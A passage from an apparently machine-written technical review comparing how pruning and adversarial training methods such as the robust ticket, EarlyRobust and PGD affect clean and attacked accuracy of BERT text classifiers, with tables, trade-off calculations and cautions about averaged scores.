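| Task | Robust ticket: clean | Robust ticket: attacked | EarlyRobust: clean | EarlyRobust: attacked | PGD: clean | PGD: attacked |
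|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | −0.3 | +43.4 | −0.25 | +52.0 | +1.15 | +18.4 |
| SST-2 | −1.1 | +21.7 | +0.6 | +10.9 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| AG News | +0.2 | +13.6 | −0.2 | +12.4 | +0.4 | +8.2 |
| QNLI | −0.1 | +12.3 | −0.2 | +13.0 | −0.4 | +6.4 |
| QQP | +0.2 | +22.4 | −0.4 | +7.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
| MNLI | −0.4 | +10.7 | – | – | – | – |

The tickets were much more robust than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning, and their clean accuracy was only slightly lower. Most of the changes in clean accuracy are too small to interpret. The largest, 1.1 points on SST-2, corresponds to about ten of 872 texts.

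The small losses in clean accuracy seem to come mostly from pruning, because removing the adversarial loss did not consistently raise it. Tickets whose mask was learned without that loss did 0.3 points better on clean text from SST-2 but 0.4 points worse on IMDB and AG News. For EarlyRobust, dropping the adversarial loss raised clean accuracy by 0.2 points on IMDB and AG News and lowered it by 0.6 on SST-2. Accuracy and robustness can also fall together. When Xi and colleagues removed the sparsity penalty from EarlyRobust's search, clean accuracy on IMDB dropped from 91.8% to 87.5%, and accuracy under attack roughly halved.

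EarlyRobust's clean accuracy looks worse when compared with that of PGD, which raised clean accuracy on all three classification datasets. On IMDB, PGD reached 93.2% and EarlyRobust 91.8%. The 1.4-point gap is about 350 of the 25,000 test reviews, too many to be sampling error. But EarlyRobust kept 33.6 points more accuracy than PGD under TextFooler.

Comparing clean scores across the two papers would exaggerate the cost. Fine-tuned BERT scored 94.1% on IMDB in the robust-ticket paper but 92.05% in the EarlyRobust paper. The robust ticket's score also fell, from 93.8% to 91.8%, when Xi and colleagues re-ran it for EarlyRobust, so something in their set-up probably lowered every score.

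### When adversarial training helps on ordinary text

More than one paper reports that PGD improves clean accuracy. FreeLB's original purpose was to improve accuracy on ordinary text, and Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues found a similar gain from PGD in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022). They trained BERT on IMDB or on MR, a smaller set of short film reviews, then tested it on the same kind of review and on Yelp business reviews. The Yelp test measures how well the classifier generalises to text unlike its training data.

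LDS, one of the methods in the table, perturbs embeddings and penalises any change in the model's output. A2T and BERT-Attack replace words in the training texts. Back translation here rewords the training texts rather than cleaning up incoming ones. The TextFooler columns give attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Training | IMDB | IMDB model on Yelp | TextFooler on IMDB | MR | MR model on Yelp | TextFooler on MR |
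|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 91.2% | 80.6% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| PGD | 93.8% | 92.1% | 94.7% | 86.6% | 88.2% | 87.8% |
| LDS | 93.2% | 92.1% | 91.5% | 86.5% | 81.8% | 88.6% |
| A2T | 92.6% | 90.0% | 86.5% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 77.9% |
| BERT-Attack | 92.6% | 90.0% | 72.8% | 84.6% | 80.4% | 79.3% |
| Back translation | 93.4% | 91.5% | 45.9% | 85.0% | 87.8% | 72.8% |

PGD improved clean accuracy in all four tests but made the classifier easier for TextFooler to fool. Training on substituted words in most cases lowered clean accuracy and made the classifier harder to fool. The model trained on MR with BERT-Attack lost almost 7 points on Yelp. Altinisik and colleagues blame substitutions that change a text's meaning. Back translation, which usually preserves meaning, fits that explanation because it barely reduced clean accuracy. It also gave the best protection against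 TextFooler, although it involves no attack.

PGD's poor robustness here may be due to its very small perturbations, which were limited to 0.003, compared with 0.1 in PlugAT. Such a weak attack probably acts mainly as a regulariser, which discourages the model from fitting noise in its training data. That would fit Tsipras and colleagues' finding that, on images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples but lowered it when there were many. Fine-tuning uses relatively few examples, and PGD's gain was larger on MR than on the bigger IMDB. Researchers could test this explanation by training the same text classifier on different amounts of data.

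Altinisik and colleagues offer another explanation, that PGD makes neurons more specialised. They fine-tuned the models to label parts of speech. For each label, they picked the most relevant neurons and checked what share of the words that activated them had that label. With PGD, the share rose from 13% to 60% for adjectives but fell from 100% to 0% for past-tense verbs. Each share comes from at most 18 words, so this is weak evidence.

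The effect on clean accuracy seems to depend on the kind and size of the perturbation, so it is not consistently a loss or a gain.

### Defending against typos or synonyms

Making a model more robust to one kind of attack can also make it less robust to another. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 against either TextGrad or their own typo attack, Charmer. They ran each kind of training five times and tested the models with one-character changes and with TextFooler. The last two columns convert the reported attack success rates into accuracy.

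| Training | Clean accuracy | One-character changes | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 33.3% | 4.5% |
| Against typos | 87.2% | 69.5% | 4.2% |
| Against word substitution | 80.9% | 26.4% | 23.2% |

Training against typos doubled accuracy under one-character changes but did not help against TextFooler. Training against word substitution helped against TextFooler but lowered accuracy on typos and clean text.

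The typo-trained model's clean accuracy was 5.2 points lower than the ordinary model's, an effect the paper describes as minimal. Some of that loss may be unrelated to the attacks, because the ordinary model appears to be a public one that someone else trained, while the defended models had only one pass through the data. The two defended models are easier to compare with each other, and the typo-trained one had 6.3 points higher clean accuracy.

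The harm to typo resistance is less certain. Word-substitution training raised the typo attack's success rate from 64.0% to 67.3%, but this increase is smaller than the standard deviation of 4.9 points between runs. The changes during training are more convincing evidence of harm, since accuracy on typos rose for about 400 steps and then declined, while accuracy under TextFooler kept improving.

Resisting the two attacks probably requires different skills. A typo often breaks a word into unfamiliar fragments, so the model has to recover the word from its spelling or context. A substitute is usually a familiar word, and the model has to avoid giving it too much weight.

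Robustness to one character-level attack may not even carry over to another. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained spam filters on some attacks and tested them on others. Robustness carried over almost completely to similar attacks but dropped sharply against homoglyphs, characters that look alike but have different codes, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". As a remedy, they combine several different classifiers and can flag a message even when only a minority of them classify it as spam. This catches more altered spam but blocks more legitimate messages.

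Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, attacked five BERT-type models that classify Arabic tweets. Before adversarial training, adding diacritics, the marks that show vowels, cut some models' accuracy by 92%. The training made the models more resistant overall, but character-level noise remained a problem.

The same change to a model can raise its accuracy under one word-substitution attack and lower it under another. In one test in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), first fine-tuning BERT on a different dataset raised its clean accuracy from 78.0% to 80.8%. Its accuracy rose from 26.0% to 29.0% under TextFooler but fell from 58.2% to 54.2% under A2T.

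### Choosing a sparsity

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how much to prune, because it can rise while robustness falls. When Jianwei Li's team tested the robust ticket on IMDB, raising the sparsity from 30% to 50% increased clean accuracy from 92.1% to 93.2% but cut accuracy under TextFooler from 55.7% to 31.5%.

One way to weigh the two is to estimate the share *q* of inputs that attackers will alter. The expected accuracy is then

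$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy}+q\times\text{accuracy under attack}$$

On IMDB, PGD is 1.4 points more accurate than EarlyRobust on clean reviews but 33.6 points less accurate on attacked ones. EarlyRobust therefore has the higher expected accuracy if *q*, the share of reviews that are attacked, is above 1.4/(1.4 + 33.6), or 4%. This threshold counts all mistakes equally. If misclassifying an attacked review does ten times as much harm as misclassifying a clean one, the threshold falls to about 0.4%.

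Treating size as a limit is easier than adding it to this formula. Suppose a developer can store at most half of BERT's main weights and needs at least 93% clean accuracy on IMDB. In the tests at 50% sparsity, EarlyRobust falls short at 90.7%. The robust ticket passes with 93.2%, but the copying method is more accurate both on clean text (94.2%) and under TextFooler (53.2%). If the developer could store only an eighth of the weights, even the copying method would fall short at 91.6%, and the developer would have to relax either the size limit or the accuracy requirement.

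If the model has no size limit, it is best to start at low sparsity, since both ticket methods were most robust with roughly 20% to 40% of the weights removed. The robust ticket's robustness rises and falls unevenly as sparsity changes, so it is safer for the developer to attack a development set with typos as well as synonyms, then choose a level whose neighbours also do well. Finally, the developer should attack the chosen model on new texts.

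### What an average can hide

A single accuracy score gives little weight to rare inputs. Suppose 2% of reviews depend on a negation, and pruning cuts accuracy on them from 80% to 50%. That lowers the average by only 0.6 points. If accuracy on the other 98% rises by 0.7 points, the average goes up slightly despite the 30-point loss. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pruned BERT, whose accuracy fell much further on HANS than on MNLI.

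*A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, cites evidence that adversarial training can create large differences in accuracy and robustness between classes or groups of data. The effect can also vary between datasets. In tests by Altinisik and colleagues, LDS raised accuracy on MR by 1.2 points but lowered the same model's accuracy on Yelp by 5.3 points. Testing only on MR's film reviews would have missed that loss.

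Averaging over attacks causes the same problem. On MR, PGD lowered A2T's success rate from 33.8% to 20.9% but raised TextFooler's from 82.1% to 87.8%. The average over four attacks still fell slightly, from 62.0% to 60.5%. An attacker can pick the attack that works best, so the highest success rate matters more than the average.

Summary scores for detectors can also be misleading. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) trained ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT, on original and attacked texts to recognise AI-written text. When an attacker replaced words with synonyms, the detector's AUROC was 0.962, meaning it ranked a random AI-written text above a random human one 96% of the time. But a website that wrongly flags many human writers will lose them. When false alarms were limited to 1% and several word-level attacks were mixed together, the detector caught only 53.3% of AI-written texts.
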